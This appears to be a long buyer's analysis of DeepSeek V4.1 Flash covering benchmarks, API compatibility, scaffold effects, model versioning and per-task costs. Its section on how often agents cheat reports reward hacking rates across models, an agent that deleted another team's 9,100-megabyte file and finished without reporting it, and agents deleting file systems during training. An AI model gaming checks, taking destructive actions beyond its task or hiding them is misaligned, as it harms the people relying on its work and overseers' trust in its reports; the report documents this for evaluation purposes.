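|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 34.9% |
| Muse Ember | 36 | 27.2% |
| V4.1 Flash, October checkpoint | 33 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Luna | below 36 | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | – |

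A three-point deficit is small but probably real. A score on one of the coding tests can easily shift by two or three points by chance, but no benchmark counts for more than 15% of the total, so the total should vary much less.

Muse Ember's lead may not matter to a company that wants a coding agent. The two models are effectively tied on FrontierCode, where the standard error is about two points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Muse Ember scored 40.9%, close to the 42.3% that DeepSeek reported for its October checkpoint in a different scaffold. About four of Muse Ember's 36 points come from how rarely it gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. That is more valuable for answering factual questions than for repairing software, where the model can test the result. The stronger argument for Muse Ember is that it costs about a quarter as much per index task.

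Claude Haiku 5.5 is probably better at programming than V4.1 Flash. It led by almost seven points on FrontierCode, about twice the standard error of the difference, and scored 20% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 13% for V4.1 Flash.

There is less evidence on GPT-6 Luna. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember beats Luna at every effort setting, which would put Luna below 36 but not necessarily below V4.1 Flash. On FrontierCode, Luna trails V4.1 Flash by less than three points, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, and that gap is too small to choose between them. On a separate index of coding agents, which tests each model in its developer's own scaffold, Luna scored 31, behind the other two American models, Haiku (37) and Muse Ember (46).

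Older cheap models are harder to place because version 5 totals were still scarce in early November. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page on Artificial Analysis' site, only 15 had a version 5 total. V4.1 Flash is very probably stronger than MiniMax-M3, because Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that Artificial Analysis already ranked July's V4 Flash above that model. It is probably also ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored one point less than V4 Pro in August, but this is less certain because such a small gap could have reversed when the tests changed. A buyer attracted by the low price of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash should compare it with V4.1 Flash on the same tasks.

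In Franzen's list, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs five times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak for new input and about six times as much for output. Its better memory for facts may justify the higher price for a company that can't supply the model with documents.

A company that needs open weights can't choose Haiku or Luna, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish those models' weights. When version 5 came out, V4.1 Flash tied with the much more expensive GLM-5.3 for first place among models with published weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by 4 November. Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a twentieth of V4.1 Flash's parameters, yet Willison reported in August that it was only one point behind V4 Pro. It would be far easier to run on a company's own hardware, so it is worth including in a trial.

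### What users preferred

Arena, a platform that ranks models by how they perform for people using them, places V4.1 Flash somewhat higher. The October checkpoint came first among open-weight models and 11th overall in Arena's rankings for agents and for web development, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a machine-written news brief. The agent ranking drew on 7,498 real sessions. V4.1 Flash led the open-weight models on confirmed task success, user feedback, reliability in running commands, and how readily it followed corrections. It called nonexistent tools or made similar tool errors in 0.48% of cases, the seventh-lowest rate of all the models.

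Unlike fixed benchmarks, these rankings reflect whether people can work with the model and correct it along the way. But users may approve of work that is wrong, for example if they like how a web page looks and don't notice a fault in its payment form.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the billing example, it might delete the failing test or change it so that any result passes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks.

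| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

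The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash matters most to buyers of low-cost models. Its factual knowledge is excellent, but a company that lets it work unsupervised would have to check how it reached each result. Grok 4.7 did almost as badly, so price alone doesn't explain the bad scores.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows no rates for DeepSeek models in its newest model reports. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst for cheating but doesn't mention DeepSeek. Gray Swan may not have tested V4.1 Flash, so its absence is not evidence that it behaves better. DeepSeek reports that agents exploited security flaws and deleted file systems during training, which is a reason to expect some cheating. Until someone measures the rate for V4.1 Flash, companies should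 keep the tests that decide whether a repair is acceptable somewhere the agent can't change them.

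## Whether the model works with existing software

Software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can usually call V4.1 Flash after a change of address, key and model name. Problems can remain after the software connects. DeepSeek's API silently ignores some settings, the model solves fewer tasks in popular scaffolds than in those used for its headline scores, and DeepSeek has repeatedly replaced a model while keeping its name. Any of these problems can occur without the others, so a company should check for each.

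### Request formats and model names

A request to a model has named fields for the conversation so far, the available tools and various settings. OpenAI and Anthropic use different fields and rules, and DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* lists a separate address for each company's format. DeepSeek supports both of OpenAI's formats, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses, and adapted its Responses support specifically for Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Claude Code uses Anthropic's format, Messages.

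Software requests V4.1 Flash by the name `deepseek-flash`. The older name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, also reaches this model, but DeepSeek says this is temporary, so companies should update software that still uses the older name.

Some of Anthropic's software accepts only model names that begin with "claude", so DeepSeek maps these names to its own models. According to DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API*, names that begin with "claude-opus" map to V4 Pro and all other Claude names map to V4.1 Flash. An employee who leaves Opus selected in Claude Code therefore gets V4 Pro, which is older and more expensive. Based on the prices listed in IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), V4 Pro costs 4.5 times as much as V4.1 Flash for new input, 3.4 times as much for output and 7.5 times as much for cache hits.

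V4 Pro can't read images either. DeepSeek replaces each image with the words "[Unsupported Image]" and processes the rest of the request. If the employee attaches a screenshot of a failed payment, V4 Pro answers without any of the information in it.

In early September, eesel AI's *How to use the DeepSeek V4 Flash API (with real code)* warned that DeepSeek silently sent Anthropic-format requests with a mistyped model name to Flash. DeepSeek now returns an error for an unknown model name, unless the name begins with "claude".

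### Settings that DeepSeek ignores or changes

Settings that DeepSeek accepts but doesn't apply are harder to notice than settings that cause an error. The table lists the ignored settings in the Anthropic format that are most likely to affect a company's software.

| What the software sends | What DeepSeek does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| `temperature`, which controls randomness | Keeps it at 1.0 while the model reasons | A low setting doesn't make answers more repeatable |
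| `budget_tokens`, a limit on reasoning | Ignores it | Reasoning runs longer and costs more than planned |
| `max_tokens`, a limit on output | Raises it for some Claude Code and OpenCode requests | The company has no strict cap on output |
| `is_error`, a flag for a failed tool | Ignores it | The model may miss the failure |
| `mcp_servers`, a list of outside tool services | Ignores it | The tools are missing |
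| `disable_parallel_tool_use` | Ignores it | The model may call several tools at once |
| `cache_control`, which marks text for caching | Ignores it | The developer can't choose what to cache |

In the billing example, suppose the test program crashes before it prints anything, and the scaffold returns an empty result with the `is_error` flag set. V4.1 Flash would receive the empty result but not the flag, and could treat the tests as passed. The scaffold should describe the failure in the result text, for example "the test program crashed".

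The temperature rule matters to companies that need the same answer to the same question, for example when classifying invoices. Many developers set the temperature to zero for this. With V4.1 Flash, that setting works only if they turn reasoning off, which could make the answers worse. Reasoning is on by default, so even a trivial first request includes reasoning that is billed as output, as eesel AI pointed out.

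Software that relies on the supplier to store conversations may also fail. OpenAI's Responses format has a `store` setting for this, but eesel AI found that DeepSeek accepted the setting without storing anything, so the software has to keep the history itself.

Two smaller differences affect billing records and long answers. In the Anthropic format, DeepSeek reports new input and cache hits as separate counts. In one of its examples, a request has 2,912 new tokens and 256 cached ones, for a total of 3,168. A cost tracker that counts only the new tokens would miss most of a long-running agent's input, which is mostly cached. When DeepSeek sends an answer piece by piece, a timeout can produce an error message without the usual label, after which the connection closes. Software that doesn't check for the final "stop" event could treat an incomplete answer as complete.

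### Tool calls and structured output

When a scaffold sends back a tool's result, it also has to send back the model's earlier reasoning. If the reasoning is missing, DeepSeek tries to recover it using the tool call IDs, and rejects the request if it needs the reasoning and can't find it. DeepSeek advises developers not to rely on this recovery. A scaffold that deletes old reasoning to save tokens could therefore pass a simple connection test and then fail after its first tool call.

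Some software forces the model to call a particular tool, often to get data in a fixed format. DeepSeek rejects such requests to V4.1 Flash unless reasoning is off. With reasoning on, it also rejects requests that require a tool call without naming a tool, if all the tools are the customer's own. The software can instead make tool calls optional, but it must then handle replies in ordinary text.

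DeepSeek's *Tool Calls* describes another way to get data in a fixed form. In strict mode, which is in beta, the model's inputs to a tool must match a schema, which describes the fields and what each may contain. For example, an accounting program could require an invoice number that follows a certain pattern, an amount above zero and a status from a list.

Strict mode requires every field to be present, so a company needs an agreed value, such as "none", for an invoice without a purchase order. The schema can't set the length of a text or the number of items in a list, so the software has to check those. Strict mode also can't guarantee that the data are correct, because an invoice number can have the right pattern but belong to another customer.

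OpenAI's format also lets developers set a schema for the model's ordinary answers. In August, before V4.1 Flash came out, *DeepSeek plugin*, a guide for developers who use the Genkit toolkit, noted that DeepSeek didn't accept such schemas, only a general instruction to answer in JSON, a common data format. Companies whose software depends on these schemas should test early whether V4.1 Flash accepts them.

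The choice of format also matters for companies with many internal tools. In the Anthropic and Responses formats, a scaffold can leave out most tool descriptions at first and add them to the end of the conversation when the model needs them, so everything before them can still count as a cache hit. In Chat Completions, the scaffold has to send the complete list each time, and changing the list can make a long cached conversation count as new input.

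V4.1 Flash accepts JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP images from users and from tools, so an agent can take a screenshot of a web page and inspect its own work. In the Anthropic format, a company can send documents as plain text or refer to a file it has already uploaded, but DeepSeek rejects a PDF placed directly in the request.

On 13 November, DeepSeek added to all three formats web search, file reading and a safety check for the model's input and output, according to its change log. Software that uses these functions is harder to move, because they belong to DeepSeek's service and don't come with the downloadable weights.

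### How much the scaffold changes the results

The model can accept every request and still do worse work in one scaffold than in another. DeepSeek measured this in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, by running the September checkpoint in eight configurations that differed only in the scaffold, including its instructions, tools and way of managing the conversation. All the runs used the same tasks and sampling settings, with maximum reasoning effort.

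| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Change from headline score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Change from headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | – | 90.3 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | −1.6 | 90.6 | – |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | −3.7 | 85.8 | −4.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | −4.4 | 88.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | −6.6 | 85.8 | −4.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | −8.0 | 86.1 | −4.5 |
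| Codex | 65.6 | −8.6 | 84.1 | −6.5 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | −8.7 | 85.0 | −5.6 |

Each headline score comes from the configuration that did best on that benchmark. The selection may not have been deliberate, since DeepSWE's official rules call for mini-SWE. But few companies use either of the two scaffolds behind these scores for everyday work.

A company that uses OpenCode can expect about 66 successes in 100 tasks like DeepSWE's, instead of 74. Engineers would have to find and redo about 35 failed tasks instead of 26, an increase of about a third. In Claude Code, the company would get about 70 successes, and failures would rise by about a sixth.

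The loss in OpenCode on DeepSWE is too large to be chance. It is four times the standard error of the difference, which is 2.1 points on the rough assumption that all attempts are independent. The loss in Claude Code is only twice the standard error, but all four versions that DeepSeek tested lost at least that much. The table shows the best of them, and their average of 68.9 is a loss of 5.3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 2.6 points lost in Claude Code could easily be chance.

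The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. The difference between mini-SWE and OpenCode is larger than the 7.3 points between V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 in DeepSeek's own table. DeepSeek's conclusion that the model's abilities "transfer well across scaffold families" is fair in the sense that no scaffold makes the model useless. The comparison doesn't show that a company using OpenCode should prefer another model, because GLM-5.3 and the cheap rivals might lose just as many points with OpenCode.

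OpenCode's low score is surprising because DeepSeek named it at launch as a partner that fully supports the model. That support means requests and tool calls work, but it doesn't guarantee the agent's best performance. Lack of training can't fully explain the score either, since DeepSeek included OpenCode in the model's training. A more likely reason is the number of tools. The two best configurations give the model only the command line, whereas DeepSeek Harness in Standard mode starts with 26 tools. With fewer tools and instructions, the model has fewer ways to go wrong. Companies whose scaffold lets them switch off unneeded tools can easily test whether doing so helps.

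Raising the reasoning effort may not make up the loss. Higher effort improved the DeepSWE score less in Claude Code than in mini-SWE or DeepSeek Harness, though it also added fewer tokens. A company that uses Claude Code may therefore lose little by choosing medium effort.

DeepSeek's October notices give only one DeepSWE score, 77.0 in mini-SWE. If the model still loses as much outside mini-SWE as before, the new checkpoint would score about 68 in OpenCode and 73 in Claude Code. Those losses may have changed, because DeepSeek optimised the update for its own Harness and for Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, among other platforms. It advises Harness users to install version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later.

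Pass rates don't show how an agent fails. DeepSeek stopped each run after 500 rounds, so an agent that repeated one useless command until the limit would count the same as one that quickly submitted a wrong repair, though it would cost far more. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If the 0.48% rate of tool errors in Arena's sessions applies to each call, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 38% chance of at least one error. A scaffold should therefore return a clear error message, let the model try again, and end the run after a set number of rounds.

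Changing scaffolds may also improve results. DeepSeek Harness has a team mode in which a lead agent assigns parts of a task to other agents and checks their combined work. On 172 ProgramBench tasks with an eight-hour limit, teams succeeded in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for single agents. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and it compared the best team setup it had observed with the best single agent. Teams and single agents had the same time limit but not necessarily the same number of tokens, so the extra successes may be expensive. In September, the Harness was still a developer preview.

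### Models that change under the same name

A company that has tested V4.1 Flash in its own scaffold still can't be sure that the results will hold, because DeepSeek decides which weights a model name refers to and has changed them often. In 2025, the name `deepseek-chat` moved to V3.1-Terminus on 22 September, to V3.2-Exp a week later and to V3.2 on 1 December. When DeepSeek updated its reasoning model in May of that year, it warned that complex tasks might use more tokens, which could raise a customer's bill even though the software needed no change.

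DeepSeek introduced the official version of V4 Flash on 31 July 2026 and retired it even sooner, after 41 days, on 10 September. Requests for the old name then went to V4.1 Flash, even though the two models have different architectures.

DeepSeek planned to do the same with V4 Pro. On 9 September, according to IT之家, it announced that requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash at Flash prices until V4.1 Pro came out. The next day, it postponed the change to noon Beijing time on 14 September. lionkor posted DeepSeek's message to customers on the forum Hacker News, in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. The message asked customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two models. They had about four days to do so before the change.

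DeepSeek's reason was that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro in performance, cost, speed and the time needed for a task. The benchmarks mostly support this, but average scores are a poor guide to how well a model will do one company's work. A company might have spent weeks tailoring its instructions to V4 Pro, and even a better model can respond to them differently.

On the evening of 11 September, DeepSeek reversed its decision. 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reported that V4 Pro would remain available after 14 September with billing unchanged, and that DeepSeek would announce any further change. DeepSeek attributed the reversal to user demand but did not describe the complaints. Customers probably objected to losing a model they had tested and having only a few days to test its replacement.

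The planned switch on 14 September therefore didn't happen. In late November, DeepSeek's documentation still listed V4 Pro as a separate model with its own price. A company that wants an agent to pass difficult tasks to a second model can still use V4 Pro, although V4.1 Flash now does better on most benchmarks.

On 17 October, DeepSeek replaced the weights behind `deepseek-flash` as well, only 37 days after the September checkpoint entered service. By early December, the October checkpoint had been in service for seven weeks.

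The update improved the model on average but may have made it worse at some tasks. Its DeepSWE score rose by 2.8 points, or about three tasks out of 113. It could, for example, have solved eight more tasks while failing five it used to solve, and a company whose work resembles those five would be worse off. Shorter answers save money, but they could leave out an explanation that an employee or another program relies on. A company can check for these problems only by rerunning a fixed set of its own tasks after each change.

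### How to keep one version

DeepSeek's API has no name for the September checkpoint, so API customers can't go back to it. A company that runs the model itself can keep either checkpoint, because the weights are open. vLLM's deployment guide suggests the September weights for anyone who needs to reproduce earlier results. The two checkpoints have the same configuration and text processing, so a company can run the same requests through both and attribute consistent differences to the weights.

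A company without suitable hardware can look for a host that gives each version its own name. EvoLink, which sells access to many models, lists `deepseek-v4.1-flash-1017` and `deepseek-v4.1-flash` separately. A buyer should ask who runs the older version, because a reseller that only forwards requests to DeepSeek couldn't supply it. The contract should also state how long the version will stay available and how much notice the host will give before retiring it. Hosts retire old versions too, as Doubleword did with V4 Flash.

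Software that works with one host may not work with another. Anthropic's software normally sends its API key in a header, a line at the top of the request, that DeepSeek accepts, but EvoLink requires a different header. The "high" reasoning setting means 75 on DeepSeek's scale of 1 to 100 but 50 in vLLM. A company that moved from DeepSeek to a host using vLLM could therefore get shorter reasoning from the same weights and might wrongly blame the host for poorer results. V4.1 Flash also writes tool calls in its own format, which the serving engine has to translate, and a translation error could look like a fault in the model.

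An agent's behaviour can change even when the model's weights are fixed, because its scaffold, tools or serving engine can change. A company that needs stable results has to record those versions too, and change one thing at a time. It also has to go without improvements until it chooses to adopt them. Automatic updates may be worth an occasional unexpected change in behaviour for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. A fixed version makes more sense for an agent that modifies billing software without close supervision.

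## What the published prices mean for the cost of a finished task

For most of the week, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.60 per million tokens of output and $0.003 per million tokens of cached input. During Chinese office hours it charges double. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how much of the input comes from the cache, and how often the result is good enough to accept.

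### Prices and peak hours

DeepSeek changed its Flash prices twice in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* lists the July rates, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the early September rates.

| Price per million tokens | Cache hit | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, July | $0.003 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, early September, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
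| V4 Flash, early September, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

DeepSeek's launch announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, advertised lower prices. They are lower than in early September, when new input cost almost 50% more. But output now costs more than twice as much off-peak as it did in July, and more than four times as much at peak. A budget based on July's prices would be far too low for a model that reasons at length. TechNode (2026) reports that customers who pay in yuan are charged 0.02, 1 and 4 yuan off-peak.

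Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. These are normal working hours in Beijing, 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. An office in New York that works from nine to five never pays the peak rate. In winter, a nine-to-five day includes one peak hour in London, two in Berlin and four and a half in Mumbai.

Running agents overnight, a common way to save money, raises costs in the eastern United States because the winter peak hours there fall between 8 p.m. and 11 p.m. and between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. A company that spreads its work evenly over the week pays about 21% more than the off-peak rate, because 35 of the 168 hours are peak hours.

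DeepSeek kept these prices for the October checkpoint, and they seem not to have changed since. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek* lists an average price of $0.18 per million tokens for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, which matches the average calculated from the peak rates. DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices and recommends checking them regularly.

### From tokens to the cost of a task

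The API cost of a task is the sum of three products:

API cost = (new input × price of new input + cached input × price of a cache hit + output × price of output) / 1,000,000

In an example with assumed numbers, the agent that repairs billing software starts with 50,000 tokens of instructions and source files and makes 40 requests. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output and 1,000 tokens of test results, and both become new input in the next request. All older input comes from the cache.

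| | Tokens | Off-peak cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 128,000 | $0.019 |
| Cached input | 3,432,000 | $0.010 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.024 |
| Total | 3,600,000 | $0.053 |

Cached input makes up 95% of the tokens but only a fifth of the cost. If the scaffold put the current time at the top of each request, nothing would come from the cache and the same repair would cost about $0.56, more than ten times as much. A fault like this doesn't affect the answers, so the company might notice it only on the bill.

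Franzen compared V4.1 Flash with expensive models using a more extreme case, in which an agent reads the same 500,000 tokens from the cache 100 times. These reads would cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash off-peak, $25 on Claude Opus 5, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 on Kimi K3. The calculation leaves out new input, output and any charge for storing the text.

Including some of these costs narrows the gap. Processing the 500,000 tokens for the first time costs $0.075 on V4.1 Flash and $2 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the 100 replies had 1,000 tokens, output would add $0.06 on V4.1 Flash and $2 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The totals would be about $0.29 and $24, so GPT-5.6 Sol would still cost about 84 times as much, down from 133 times.

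The example also assumes that the cache never fails. If ten of the 100 requests missed it, the cost of reading the text on V4.1 Flash would rise from $0.15 to about $0.89. Because DeepSeek discounts cached input so heavily, even a low rate of misses can account for most of the input bill.

DeepSeek charges extra for web searches, at $0.75 per 1,000 calls to its search service, and the same rate for calls that fetch a page. Since 31 October, it has also charged for calls that agents make through its server-side tools in Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness. Twenty searches during the repair would add 1.5 cents, more than a quarter of the token cost.

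### How low-cost rivals and other hosts compare

In September, V4.1 Flash was cheap even among low-cost models, but not the cheapest. Franzen listed these prices per million tokens.

| Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, Contributor versions | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| MiMo-V2.5 Flash | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
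| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 |

At peak hours, V4.1 Flash costs the same as MiniMax-M3 and more than GPT-5.6 Luna for new input. A company in Singapore that compared only these two columns would see little reason to choose V4.1 Flash.

The table has no column for the price of cached input, which matters a great deal for agents. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input on GPT-5.6 Sol. If it does the same for Luna, the billing repair would cost about 14 cents, compared with 5 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and 11 cents at peak. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely.

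The choice of host can change the cost just as much. On 8 October, MapleHill Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of the September checkpoint. The table shows nine of them, with prices per million tokens and the cost of the billing repair at those prices. A dash means no figure was listed.

| Host | New input | Cache hit | Output | Precision | Tokens per second | Uptime | Billing repair |
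|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.004 | $0.42 | 8-bit | 145 | 100.0% | $0.048 |
| StreamLake | $0.144 | $0.003 | $0.576 | 8-bit | 119 | 100.0% | $0.052 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | – | – | 100.0% | $0.053 |
| Relace | $0.018 | $0.01 | $1.00 | – | 23 | 100.0% | $0.077 |
| Decart | $0.09 | $0.018 | $0.18 | 4-bit | – | 97.5% | $0.080 |
| Fireworks | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | – | 48 | 82.9% | $0.107 |
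| Makora | $0.27 | $0.009 | $1.15 | 8-bit | 218 | 99.7% | $0.111 |
| CoreWeave | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.65 | 8-bit | 189 | 99.9% | $0.155 |
| Wafer | $0.045 | $0.044 | $1.20 | – | 94 | 100.0% | $0.205 |

Wafer charges less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input, but the repair costs almost four times as much on Wafer because it barely discounts cached input. The advertised best price can also mislead. MapleHill Labs' headline lists Relace's rates as $0.018 for input and $0.18 for output, but the output price is Decart's. Relace charges $1.00 for output.

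Some hosts also sell the same weights at several service levels. For the October checkpoint, DeepInfra charged $0.098 for new input and $0.294 for output, with a "flex" option about 20% cheaper and a "priority" option 50% more expensive, according to MapleHill Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The flex option was up 94.6% of the time on the day after the release, so it would suit work that can wait.

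Prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, can change within days. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded six price changes for the October checkpoint between 17 and 26 November. The output price started at $0.108, rose and fell several times, and ended at $0.60. Because DeepSeek's own prices were stable, the changes probably reflect which host's offer OpenRouter displayed. A company that needs a predictable bill should choose a particular host instead of taking the cheapest each day.

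A low price can also come with lower accuracy. Hosts save memory and computation by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits, which rounds them more coarsely, or by limiting the length of answers. To measure the effect, Artificial Analysis runs six open-weight models itself and compares its results with the hosts'. It uses 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about texts of roughly 100,000 tokens, each repeated several times. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 endpoints (access points to a model) scored significantly below its own results. Chance alone would explain only two or three of these if Artificial Analysis used the usual 95% threshold.

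DeepSeek's own endpoint for the October checkpoint scored 101% of the reference, so there is no sign that the company saves money by serving a worse version of its model. A test like this is a more reliable guide to quality than the precision label, because one host may handle four-bit numbers better than another.

Reliability varies too. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 endpoints for the September checkpoint. Nine had no failed requests, but the worst failed on 10.8% of them. At that rate, the billing agent would have to repeat about four of its 40 requests. The wait for the first word of an answer, including any reasoning time, ranged from 6 seconds to more than three minutes. The fastest endpoint, Baseten's FAST service, was also the most expensive, at 5.1 times DeepInfra's average price.

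### What tasks cost in independent tests

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index from the tokens each model used and the prices of new input, cached input and output. The average for the September checkpoint of V4.1 Flash was $0.27 at peak rates. Artificial Analysis also gives the number of output tokens in its comparison with Grok 4.5, so readers can calculate output's share of the cost.

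| Average per task, index version 4.3 | V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 89,000 | 27,000 |
| Reasoning tokens included in these | 63,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of output | $0.11 | $0.16 |
| Cost of input | $0.16 | $0.88 |
| Total | $0.27 | $1.04 |

V4.1 Flash generated more than three times as many output tokens as Grok 4.5 and still cost about a quarter as much. With the standard mix of cached input, new input and output, Grok 4.5 cost 6.6 times as much per million tokens, but only 3.9 times as much per task.

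Input accounted for about 60% of V4.1 Flash's cost per task, so halving the output would directly save only about a fifth of the bill. Shorter replies would also reduce the input cost, because there would be less text to send back later. The split between input and output depends on the type of task. Across the whole test, which includes thousands of short questions, V4.1 Flash generated 253 million output tokens, which would have cost about $304, or 64% of the $477 total. The output price matters most for a chatbot that answers short questions, while the cost of a long-running agent depends more on the input price and the cache.

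Off-peak, the same average task would cost between 13 and 14 cents. Artificial Analysis counted 210 million output tokens for the October checkpoint, 17% fewer than for the September checkpoint, which supports DeepSeek's claim of shorter answers. However, the cost per task fell only from $0.27 to $0.26. The two tests used slightly different versions of the index, so this comparison is approximate.

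These figures look much worse than those that made DeepSeek's previous model, V4 Flash, famous. In August, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported that V4 Flash cost about 3 cents per task, against 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. The headline, *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*, calls V4 Flash the cheapest model in the world to run.

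The rise from 3 to 27 cents comes mainly from harder tests and higher prices. Running the July version of V4 Flash through the whole index cost $72. The same tokens would cost about $280 at V4.1 Flash's peak rates, almost four times as much, and about $140 off-peak. The rest of the increase comes from longer tasks and differences between the models.

After the price rise, DeepSeek may no longer be cheaper than its low-priced rivals. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that, on the older index, V4 Flash cost 3 cents per task and GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents. At V4.1 Flash's rates, the same V4 Flash tasks would have cost about 6 cents each off-peak and 12 cents at peak. A company that expects DeepSeek to be the cheapest supplier would need to check this on its own work.

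On the newest index, the October checkpoint costs $0.60 per task at peak rates, more than twice as much as before. The price per token is unchanged, but the cost per task rose because the tasks are harder and take longer. Meta's Muse Ember scores three points higher and costs about $0.15. When Artificial Analysis introduced the new version of the index, it reported a cost of $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the ten highest-scoring models at the end of October. V4.1 Flash is much cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $10.04, but it has lost much of its price advantage over the cheaper American models.

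### How reasoning effort changes the cost

DeepSeek passes the reasoning effort to the model as a number in its instructions. During training, DeepSeek taught the model what the number means by deducting points for long reasoning, and it deducted fewer points when the requested effort was high. The deduction for a response in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, is

min(C, k(b) × reasoning tokens / reference length), where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ).

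Here b is the requested effort, b_min is the lowest effort used in training, k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, τ sets how quickly the penalty rate falls as effort rises, and C is the largest deduction allowed. Raising the effort by τ divides the penalty rate by about 2.7. DeepSeek compared each response only with others at the same effort, so the model learned to be brief at low settings without having its short answers scored against longer ones from high settings.

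Raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved the results on all three sets of tests in the report but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |

According to DeepSeek, an effort setting between 60 and 80 gives most of the accuracy of the maximum setting with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 makes an agent's runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for a marginal gain. DeepSeek's API offers three settings, low (50), high (75) and max (100), so "high" falls within the recommended range.

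Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern for the October checkpoint, at peak prices, but the savings were smaller than DeepSeek's token counts might suggest.

| Setting | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 32 | $0.60 | 13.9 minutes |
| High | 29 | $0.46 | 10.7 minutes |
| No reasoning | 19 | $0.43 | 6.7 minutes |

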